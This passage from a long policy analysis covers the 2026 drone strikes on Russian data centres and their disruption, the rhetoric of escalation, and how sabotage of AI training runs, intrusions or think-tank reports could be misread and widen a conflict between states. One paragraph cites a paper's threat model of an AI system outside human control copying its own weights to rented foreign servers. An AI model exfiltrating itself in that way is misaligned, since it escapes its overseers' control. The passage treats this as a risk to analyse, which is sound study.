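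The last confirmed target was a large data centre that the state-owned bank Sberbank was building in Balakovo, in the Saratov region. Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, acknowledged the drone attack, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026). The regional governor said the drones had killed one person in the city and damaged homes, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026).

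A strike on a fifth Russian site is less certain. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) says drones also hit a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte. But a review of the October strikes, published on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, mentions only outages at VK, the network's owner. Neither side appears to have hit another large data centre between late October and early December, though the war continued and neither government announced a limit on such strikes.

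### What stopped working

Yandex supplies search, maps, email, payments, taxis and cloud hosting for more than 50,000 businesses, according to *Data centre warfare* (DIESL, 2026), an analysis by researchers at Aalto University in Finland. On the day of the Sasovo strike, the monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70% of normal (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*).

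The disruption grew after the strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir, which left three of Yandex's six data centres damaged. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) describes problems with a fast-food chain's app, news websites, St Petersburg's airport and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. Some users of Yandex's payment service said they could not access their money, including one who said they had none left for food. Yandex replied that the funds were safe but could not say when everything would work again.

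The strikes also disrupted services in other countries. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food through Yandex's apps, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar trouble. Some governments in the region also rely on Yandex. DIESL estimates that about 11% of public-sector internet domains in Tajikistan and 7% in Kazakhstan used Yandex for email in 2025. These countries lost services, but nobody had used force against them, so they had little reason to classify the strikes as attacks on themselves.

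The attack near Vladimir also left 5,000 residents without electricity, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru. Such harm can make a strike seem more serious.

Ukraine was better prepared for such an exchange. In 2022 it moved its core government systems to American cloud providers, and its largest bank reportedly did the same. Russia requires companies to keep Russians' personal data inside the country, and sanctions make foreign hosting hard to use, so a few domestic firms hold a great deal of data. DIESL therefore considers Russia more vulnerable, even though Russia had intensified its strikes first. The Russian state may have suffered less than the public, since only about 5% of the public-sector domains that DIESL checked depended directly on Yandex.

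### Confirmed damage and estimates of the setback to AI

Yandex confirmed the main physical damage. It said the drones had completely disabled several modules at Kaluga (Meduza, *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out*, 2026). After the third strike, it said the Vladimir site had shut down and its remaining infrastructure was unstable (Antoniuk, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, 2026).

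A month later, most services were running again. Yandex had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and said the other 3% was permanently lost, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Amazon had taken more than six months to announce its own permanent losses in the Gulf.

According to the same report, the sites hit in October made up roughly 11% of Russia's data centre capacity. The figure comes from Benson (2026), *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, published two days before the Balakovo strike, so it probably covers only the Yandex sites. It also measures the size of the sites rather than the damage. Kaluga lost only some of its modules, so Russia lost less than 11% of its capacity, at least once Yandex had restarted the equipment that still worked.

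The strikes probably damaged AI equipment, but this is unconfirmed. Yandex trains its AI models partly on three supercomputers: Chervonenkis and Lyapunov at Sasovo, and Galushkin at Vladimir. Chervonenkis is Russia's most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputer and ranked 19th in the world before the 2022 invasion. All three were out of service indefinitely by mid-October, according to the science news site T-invariant, whose article Meduza republished as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026).

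Four computing specialists told T-invariant that the machines had probably suffered serious damage even if the flames never reached them. Yandex cools its servers with filtered air from outside. After a fire, that air can carry soot onto the circuit boards. Carbon in the soot conducts electricity and causes short circuits between closely spaced contacts, while other products of the fire corrode the metal. Liquid cooling would have protected the servers better, but the specialists doubted that Yandex had finished installing it.

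They explain how a fire could ruin the supercomputers, but only an inspection can establish whether it did. On the evening of the Sasovo strike, Yandex did not yet know whether it could restore the equipment there. The extent of the damage depends largely on how well the filters worked and how quickly someone stopped the fans.

Estimates of the delay vary because they cover different things. The newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs at the damaged sites could take up to six months. T-invariant's specialists thought that cleaning the supercomputers could take months and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years, because the chips are hard to get. According to the article, Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November. These are forecasts, and no one has published a measurement of how far the strikes set back Russian AI. Russian developers were already short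 of chips and electricity, so the effect of the strikes would be hard to separate from a slowdown that was happening anyway.

The Sberbank building was unfinished, so losing it would affect future capacity rather than current services. CNA called that strike an attack on Russia's "AI ambitions". Ukraine may have chosen the site to set back those ambitions, but Zelenskyy publicly explained the earlier strikes as retaliation and did not say that Ukraine was trying to slow Russian AI. If the specialists are right, the strikes may still have caused the kind of delay that supporters of MAIM expect from sabotage.

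### Who started it

Each government said it was responding to the other. Zelenskyy's account fits the dates, since Russia had announced its strikes on Kyiv's data centres before Ukraine attacked Sasovo.

On 15 October, President Putin told a business association, "They started it. They shouldn't have started it." The Moscow Times took him to be talking about Ukraine's attacks on Russian data centres, and pointed out that this contradicted his own Defence Ministry. However, according to Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026), it is unclear whose strikes on data centres he meant.

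Putin was answering the founder of the online retailer Wildberries, who had brought up Ukrainian attacks on its warehouses. Putin then mentioned energy facilities and "other sites, including data centers". Ukraine had been attacking retailers' warehouses since at least August, before Russia stepped up its strikes on data centres. If the exchange of strikes began with warehouses, Putin's claim is easier to defend. Ukraine could answer that Russia started the war and had been bombing Ukrainian power stations since 2022.

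Each government could choose a category of target and a starting date that made the other the first to escalate, so the two did not necessarily disagree about the facts. A rule such as "no one bombs data centres first" would not have settled the argument, because one side could treat its attack on a data centre as a reply to an attack on a warehouse.

Once both sides were hitting data centres, they broadly replied in kind. After the first two strikes on Yandex, Russia hit Tenet's data centre in Odesa, and the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty presented attacks on Ukrainian data centres as retaliation for the Yandex strikes. But Russia had been attacking them for weeks, so it might have struck Tenet's anyway. Dmitry Perminov, a Russian senator, described a broader response, telling Lenta.ru that Russian forces regularly answered such attacks by hitting bridges, supply routes and arms factories.

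This pattern also appeared in attacks on other infrastructure. In November, Russia fired missiles at three bridges in Kyiv in revenge for an attack on the bridge to Crimea, according to a Financial Times report listed by the Ukrainian site vlasti.net.

A reply in kind can also differ greatly in its effects from the attack it answers. A strike on a Kyiv office building and a strike on Yandex's main computing sites belong on the same rung of an escalation ladder, but the strikes on Yandex disrupted services in at least seven countries. Russia could have treated this wider disruption as an escalation by Ukraine. Its officials complained about the attacks, but none is known to have made that argument.

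### What Russian officials called the strikes

Russian diplomats called Ukraine's strikes terrorism. Rodion Miroshnik, a Foreign Ministry ambassador who deals with alleged Ukrainian crimes, said the data centres were civilian infrastructure because they provided communications and services to residents. He said Ukraine was trying to make ordinary people's lives unbearable and influence their mood, which "can be considered terrorist". The military broadcaster Zvezda reported that Konstantin Dolgov, who also holds the rank of ambassador, called the attack on Yandex terrorism of the purest kind.

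The Kremlin's public statements were more restrained. The state news agency RIA Novosti reported that its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said on 13 October that Yandex was dealing with the consequences and that the government was discussing the matter. Putin held a meeting on cybersecurity the next day. In the public part, he spoke of "direct and hybrid aggression from abroad" but did not mention the strikes.

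None of these officials is reported to have invoked Russia's nuclear doctrine or mentioned nuclear weapons in connection with the data centres. Calling an attack "terrorism" lets a government condemn it without committing to a particular response, and the label matches none of the doctrine's conditions for nuclear use.

Medvedev's November article on the doctrine came closest, though press accounts of it do not mention data centres. Sanders (2026) reports in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* that Medvedev wrote that Russia weighed the actual damage against the response. By that test, several weeks of disrupted services and some lost customer data would fall far short of justifying nuclear use. The week before, Putin had signed a declaration with Trump and Xi Jinping reaffirming that nobody can win a nuclear war.

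The doctrine's condition on mass air attacks did not make nuclear use likely either. On the day Medvedev's article appeared, Vedomosti reported that Russian air defences had shot down 819 Ukrainian drones in 24 hours. Attacks on that scale had not led Russia to use nuclear weapons, so a few drones hitting a server hall were unlikely to do so.

The Balakovo strike carried a different kind of risk, because one of Russia's largest nuclear power stations is in the same area and a drone could have strayed into it. Nothing suggests that Ukraine aimed at the plant, and the governor said that all the city's infrastructure was "operating normally", according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes a Sberbank data center in Russia* (2026).

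Russia's descriptions of the two sides' data centres are hard to reconcile. It considered Kyivstar's site a military target because soldiers used the company's internet service, but considered Yandex's sites civilian because residents used their services. Kyivstar also serves millions of civilians. Russia may have had evidence that the Ukrainian servers were used for military work, but it has not published any.

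Zelenskyy's explanation also has a legal weakness. Russia and Ukraine have both joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so retaliation alone cannot justify a strike. Ukraine would have to show that Yandex's sites contributed to Russian military action. Some cybersecurity experts said that Russian bot traffic fell to 49% of its usual level after the strikes, and Zelenskyy welcomed the drop in online "provocations". But lawyers generally do not accept propaganda alone as a military contribution, even if Russian propagandists used Yandex's servers.

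### Ordinary targets or an unusual case

One reading of the exchange is that data centres have become ordinary targets in war. Putin mentioned them in passing, after warehouses and energy facilities. Neither government issued a special warning before the strikes or demanded a special response after them. Iran had already bombed Amazon's sites in March. Russian data centre operators are reportedly buying anti-drone equipment, as an oil company might for a refinery.

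The main objection is that Russia and Ukraine had little reason to treat the strikes as anything more. Russia was far behind the United States and China in AI before it lost any supercomputers. Nobody expected Yandex to build a system that would give Russia lasting dominance, so neither country had reason to think the strikes had prevented that.

The war was also already extremely violent. When Zelenskyy spoke about the Sasovo strike, which hurt nobody, he was also answering questions about Russian attacks on Pryluky and Kramatorsk that had killed about 60 people. Russia was bombing Ukrainian cities and infrastructure before it lost any data centres, so it had few conventional ways to make its response noticeably harsher. Russia's apparent restraint may partly reflect a lack of further options short of nuclear weapons.

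The Kremlin's interest in AI somewhat supports the first reading. Putin has made AI central to his plans for investment and growth, and wants Russia to have its own "sovereign" AI infrastructure. Yet his government responded to the probable loss of the country's best-known AI supercomputers much as it responded to other economic damage. Putin may want AI to raise productivity without believing that it will decide the balance of power.

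The two explanations are compatible. The wars in Ukraine and the Gulf provide good evidence that states already at war will bomb commercial data centres and that the victims will not treat this as a special red line. But neither war involved a leading AI project or an attack in peacetime, so the pattern might not hold in those cases. The intensity of the war is the better supported reason for doubt, because the fighting in both regions had started before anyone hit a data centre. A leading AI power would plausibly react more strongly, but none has yet lost a major training site to an attack.

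## How a misread signal could widen a conflict

In the Gulf and in Ukraine, the victims could see that someone had bombed their data centres, and they usually knew who. A government at peace may have much less evidence, such as a failed training run, an intruder in a network or an alarming article from abroad. If it guesses wrongly, it may start a conflict that neither side wanted. Wildeford and Delaney think confrontations over AI could become more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, partly because the rules of engagement are far less clear.

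### An accident mistaken for sabotage

Large training runs break down often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a Meta training run on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of these stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Most did little harm, because the run could resume from a recently saved copy of the model.

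When Google trained PaLM, a large language model it described in 2022, the model's error rate jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions. The engineers got past each jump by going back to an earlier saved version of the model and skipping a few hundred batches of data. The same batches caused no trouble when the engineers used them to train a different saved version, so bad data alone was not the cause. An investigator who already suspected a rival of tampering with the data might have seen the jumps as evidence of it.

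Whether a suspicious failure points to sabotage depends partly on how common sabotage is. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose a certain pattern, such as an unexplained login shortly before a crash, appears in 90% of sabotaged runs and 2% of ordinary faults. If sabotage causes a share p of failures, the chance that a failure with this pattern is sabotage is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.02(1 − p)). The table applies this formula to 100,000 failures, using invented numbers.

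| | Ordinary times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed share of failures due to sabotage | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Sabotaged runs that show the pattern | 90 of 100 | 4,500 of 5,000 |
| Ordinary faults that show the pattern | 1,998 of 99,900 | 1,900 of 95,000 |
| Chance that the pattern means sabotage | About 4% | About 70% |

Both columns use the same evidence. They differ only in how likely officials thought an attack was beforehand, and that difference turns a probable accident into a probable attack. It is reasonable to be more suspicious in a crisis, since a rival may be more likely to attack then. But nobody knows how often states sabotage training runs, so officials would have to guess this starting probability, even though it affects the conclusion most.

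A crisis can also make the pattern less informative, because frightened staff search harder and notice odd logins they would normally ignore. If the pattern then turned up in 10% of ordinary faults instead of 2%, the 70% would fall to about 32%, but officials still relying on the old rate would not notice. Even at 2%, a training run that stopped as often as Llama 3's would produce about eight suspicious stops in 54 days without any sabotage.

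From there, a war could start in a few steps. A government that wrongly blames its rival for the sabotage might disbelieve the rival's denial, since a guilty government would also deny it, and reply with a cyberattack on one of the rival's data centres. The rival knows it did nothing, so it sees the attack as unprovoked. When it retaliates, the first government takes this real attack as proof that it was right to blame the rival.

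In February 1998, hackers broke into US military computers while Washington was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the intrusions came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and American officials suspected Iraq. The hackers turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them. Investigators found them within weeks, before anyone had retaliated against Iraq.

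*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that an AI system outside human control could itself become a threat, able to copy its own weights and run itself on rented servers. If such a system copied itself to a foreign server, the company that noticed its weights moving might blame the country where the server was located, even if no government was involved. The paper also lists the loss of confident attribution among the ways AI could make deterrence fail.

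Several failures close together can also look like an attack when they have an innocent cause. Suppose five AI laboratories lose service in the same week because each rushed to install a fix for a newly discovered software flaw and broke its own systems. Investigators who knew about the fixes would expect more ordinary failures than usual, so they would treat the cluster as weaker evidence of an attack. But during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, officials would find it much harder to wait for engineers to find the cause.

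### Spying mistaken for preparation to attack

The political scientist Ben Buchanan explained in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) how two states that only want to be safe can frighten each other by spying. He adapted the older idea of the security dilemma, in which one state arms to defend itself and its neighbour, unsure why, arms in response. In Buchanan's version, the alarming act is breaking into a network.

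States have two reasons to break into a rival's systems long before any conflict. An attacker needs time to get inside a system and learn how it works, so a government that might want to disable one in a war has to start in peacetime. A government that only wants to defend itself may also break in, to learn what its rival is planning and which tools the rival's hackers use. The two kinds of intrusion look much the same to the victim, which can't relax even if it guesses the present motive correctly, because the motive may change.

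AI strengthens the defensive reason for spying. Satellites can show how big a data centre is but not what it is training, so a government that fears a rival's superintelligence has to look inside the rival's networks. Supporters of MAIM want both sides to know an escalation ladder that starts with this kind of espionage. Suppose American spies enter a Chinese laboratory's training servers to check how far a project has got. The laboratory finds them and concludes that they have come to sabotage the training run. China then plants backdoors in American data centres so that it can respond in kind, and the Americans find them.

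Each government now has evidence that the other is preparing an attack. Each knows that hidden access is useful only until the other side discovers it and shuts it off. In a crisis, a government that expects to lose its access within days may decide to use it first, even though neither had planned to attack when the spying began.

The main objection to Buchanan's argument is that states have caught each other's hackers many times without going to war. American officials concluded that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage, and still responded mildly. The argument therefore explains distrust better than it explains war. A misread intrusion would be more dangerous if a government thought a rival was about to gain a lasting advantage from AI, because the government would have less time to find out what the intruder wanted.

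Buchanan recommends better basic security, among other measures. If fewer intrusions succeed, governments have fewer to misread. Spies can also make their purpose clearer by avoiding systems, such as cooling controls, whose main use to an intruder is sabotage.

### A limited strike mistaken for a disarming one

A disarming strike aims to destroy enough of an enemy's nuclear weapons, or of the system that controls them, to prevent retaliation. A government that bombs one data centre to delay an AI project has a much smaller aim, but the victim has to judge the attack while it is still going on.

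In China, geography could make it difficult to tell an attack on data centres from an attack on nuclear forces. Since 2022 the Chinese government has encouraged companies to build data centres inland, including in Gansu and Inner Mongolia. Researchers studying satellite images in 2021 found large new fields of missile silos in the same two regions. The data centres and the silos can be hundreds of kilometres apart, but a radar crew watching missiles cross the coast could not be sure which they were heading for. An attacker that sent bombers so far inland would probably also hit radars and air defences along the way, as it would before an attack on the silos. The confusion would be greater if any of the damaged sites also served nuclear command or warning.

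China might respond by moving its mobile launchers out of their bases and putting its nuclear forces on alert, purely as a precaution. American satellites would detect this. If Washington mistook it for preparation to launch, it might consider destroying the launchers before they scattered, which is the disarming strike China had feared.

In September 2026 Hu Xijin (2026), the retired editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, suggested that if the United States bombed data centres in China, China should fire an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead at a target on American soil. He meant it as a limited reply, but it would create the same problem in the other direction, because American warning crews would see a missile of a type built to carry nuclear weapons and would not learn what was in it until it landed. The US Congress refused in the 2000s to pay for conventional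 warheads on submarine-launched Trident missiles, partly because Russia might have mistaken one for a nuclear attack.

Size is the best clue that an attack is limited. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm, partly because he did not expect a real first strike to begin with only five. By the same reasoning, a state that wanted its attack on a data centre to look limited would use few weapons and avoid radars and command posts, though this would also make the attack more likely to fail.

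Petrov's reasoning would not help much after a cyberattack, because the victim may find one disabled network and not know how many others the attacker has entered. On the other hand, China has missile submarines and mobile launchers that are hard to destroy all at once, so its leaders would not have to decide within minutes. In the nuclear war game that Schneider and colleagues ran, the teams that knew only that their command system was vulnerable became more cautious, and none used nuclear weapons.

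### A think tank mistaken for a government

Hu was reacting to *Superpowers and AGI*, a report published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI exists or is about to, and asks how it would affect the competition between the United States and China.

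The report's summary does not mention military strikes. One of its nine recommendations is that the US government hold an exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to open diplomatic channels with China about AI. The summary also expresses doubt that AGI would automatically bring dominance, and says that AGI is less of a guiding aim for China's AI community than for Silicon Valley.

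The body of the report is blunter, judging by the passages Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. A "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's AGI by sending in agents or by hacking, and a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes adds that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". He also warned that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama*, quotes him calling one option, apparently military strikes, the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to war.

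At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He compared this to how an earlier generation of officials studied the science of nuclear weapons before deciding on policy.

The next day the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, combined the report and the remarks in a story about calls for the United States to consider military strikes. The story kept most of the qualifications, including that Stokes had in mind a surprise Chinese breakthrough and wanted officials to weigh the risk of a general war. It also quoted William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, who called striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

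Other outlets dropped many of the qualifications when they picked up the story. Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site, wrote in its headline that the think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres. A video report by Kankan News (2026), a Shanghai outlet, said Stokes wanted intelligence agencies to work out what they needed to know to carry out a strike, when he had been talking about what they needed to know to justify one. The Kankan version has the agencies choosing targets and leaves out the possibility that they might find no justification for a strike.

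Western outlets simplified the story at least as much. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented the idea as a plain instruction from a former official. WinFuture's German article *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) said that Washington would have to be ready to destroy the infrastructure if China neared a breakthrough, and that Chinese state media had equated the idea with terrorism, though it did not name an outlet. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, repeated the claim with a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. An intelligence analyst who relied on automatic summaries of the foreign press might never see the original wording.

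Most of these outlets did at least make clear who was speaking. Guancha said a think-tank report is not a US government decision, although it thought the discussion poisoned the atmosphere. 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese account, separated the report's hypothetical scenario from what Stokes said at the event.

Hu took the report more seriously as a guide to American intentions. He pointed out that Stokes had worked in government and might return to it, and that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later coordinated Asia policy in the White House. Elbridge Colby, who now runs policy at the Pentagon, also worked at CNAS between government jobs. Hu's argument is reasonable, because American think tanks do influence policy and a Chinese official would be unwise to ignore them. But it would be a mistake to treat one author's option as a plan the government had already adopted.

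Hu's conclusions show how such a mistake could reinforce itself. He wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war, and hit American bases and data centres in Asia as well as the American mainland. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, and hoped that Chinese think tanks would publish proposals to match. He said he wanted to prevent a war by making the consequences clear. But an American reader could mistake Hu's article for Beijing's policy as easily as a Chinese reader could mistake Stokes's report for Washington's. If China then built warheads faster for reasons of its own, the buildup would seem to follow from Hu's article, and people in Washington who wanted to prepare for strikes would have a stronger case.

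Hu described himself as a private citizen and wrote that neither government's officials publicly speculate about such a showdown. The episode did not stop the two governments from talking about AI, since President Xi Jinping went to Washington as planned later that month. Stokes wanted such talks, and CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) lists an earlier article in which he and his colleague Daniel Remler urged the two countries to agree on measures to prevent accidents with military AI.

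A government could correct this kind of misunderstanding by saying that the report is not its policy, though it may not want to. An American official who publicly ruled out bombing Chinese data centres would reassure Beijing but also give up a threat that Washington might want to keep vague.

### The new channel and older hotlines

At the Washington summit of 23 to 25 September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. The next round of talks was due by November.

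Even the announcement left room for misunderstanding. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The Chinese one refers to "AI incidents" and the American one to "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. A Chinese officer who did not know this might think the American side would use the channel only for superintelligence.

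The agreed wording also leaves open what counts as an incident. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed early warnings and sharing information about AI risks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, which suggests they were thinking more of dangerous models than of bombed or hacked data centres. A separate promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), may be more useful in the event of a missile strike.

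Hotlines have helped before. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership what the aircraft were for, so that Moscow would not think the United States was joining the war.

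A hotline only helps if someone answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The obvious remedy, which Kelly and his co-authors put in their title, is for officials to get used to talking before they need to. The equipment also has to survive the crisis. Kelly's organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, runs a project called CATALINK to build a crisis communications system that keeps working when ordinary networks fail. An attack on AI infrastructure, such as data centres or the grid, could also bring down the networks that leaders would use to discuss it.

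Secrecy limits what the two sides can say to each other. A forum comment, *My Cyberwarfare Concerns*, observes that a state that enters negotiations to end a cyber conflict may reveal that it was one of the attackers. Its author worries that cyber conflicts can escalate in many ways but have few ways to de-escalate. A government that had secretly sabotaged a training run as a small warning would struggle to explain its intent to its rival without admitting to the attack.

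### Notices, forensics and statements of intent

A government can send a rival an incident notice to explain an accident or a test before the rival draws its own conclusions. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Similarly, a government might report that one of its large AI data centres had lost power and that it did not suspect an attack. The rival would then know that nobody was about to blame it. But the notice would reveal a weakness and perhaps a secret project. Much of the information would also belong to a company with its own reasons to keep quiet.

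Notices can get lost, too. On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia of the launch, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase he would use to order a nuclear attack. The rocket flew away from Russia and the alarm passed.

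Shared forensics, in which both sides or a neutral party examine the evidence together, would help most when an accident looks like sabotage. One more good test can do more to resolve the doubt than reassurance over the telephone. In the crisis example above, the first pattern left a 70% chance of sabotage. Suppose investigators carry out a second, independent test, which also detects 90% of sabotage and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary faults. A negative result would lower the chance of sabotage to about 19%, and a positive result would raise it to about 99%.

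A joint investigation would be hard to arrange because the logs of a training run contain some of a company's most valuable secrets, and a rival's experts would be well placed to steal them. Even joint findings may not persuade everyone. After the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank in 2010, killing 46 sailors, South Korea brought in experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. The investigators blamed a North Korean torpedo, but North Korea denied it and China did not accept the finding. A neutral laboratory that both governments had chosen beforehand might do better, provided it could work in days instead of months.

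An attacker can also announce what it intends. In June 2025, Iran gave notice before firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar in response to US strikes on its nuclear sites. Nobody was hurt, Trump publicly thanked Iran for the warning, and a ceasefire followed. The notice made it easier to see the attack as a limited gesture.

Warning the victim before a strike would be less attractive to a state that wanted to set back a rival's AI. The victim could not move its servers in a few hours, but it could copy the model weights to another site and save the most valuable result of the project. A promise to hit only one building is also weak evidence of restraint, since an attacker planning something much larger could make the same promise. The victim would have more reason to believe it if the attacker's behaviour matched, for example if the attacker's other forces stayed at their normal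 level of alert.

### When doubt prevents a war

All of these remedies aim to establish the truth quickly. This is not always safer, because a government that can't be sure who attacked it has an excuse to do nothing, and it may lose that excuse if it makes the evidence public.

The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that enemies sometimes help each other hide their involvement in a conflict. The US government knew that Soviet pilots were fighting American ones in the Korean War, but it kept quiet because the American public might have demanded war with the Soviet Union.

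The same approach has worked after an airstrike. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Syria that Israel believed was a nuclear reactor. Israel said nothing in public. According to David Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012), Israeli officials thought silence would make it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. Assad said the target was an unused military building, and Syria did not strike back. Israel admitted the attack only in 2018. If the two governments had been exchanging satellite pictures over a hotline that week, Assad might have found it harder to pretend that little had happened.

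This is a strong argument against publishing everything, but it applies only when the attack is real and the victim wants to let the matter drop. If a training run has failed by accident and the victim already blames its rival, leaving the cause in doubt protects nobody, and the accused government needs a way to show that it did nothing. Syria also had an unusually good reason to stay quiet, because it had been hiding the reactor. A publicly traded AI company could not easily deny the existence of its largest campus.

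The two aims conflict less if the facts stay private. Officials could use a confidential channel to compare evidence and rule out an accident, while telling the public as little as possible until they had decided what to do. Leaders would then know what had happened and could still choose a mild response. The US–China channel might work this way if both governments agree that suspected sabotage counts as an incident and trust each other not to leak the conversation.
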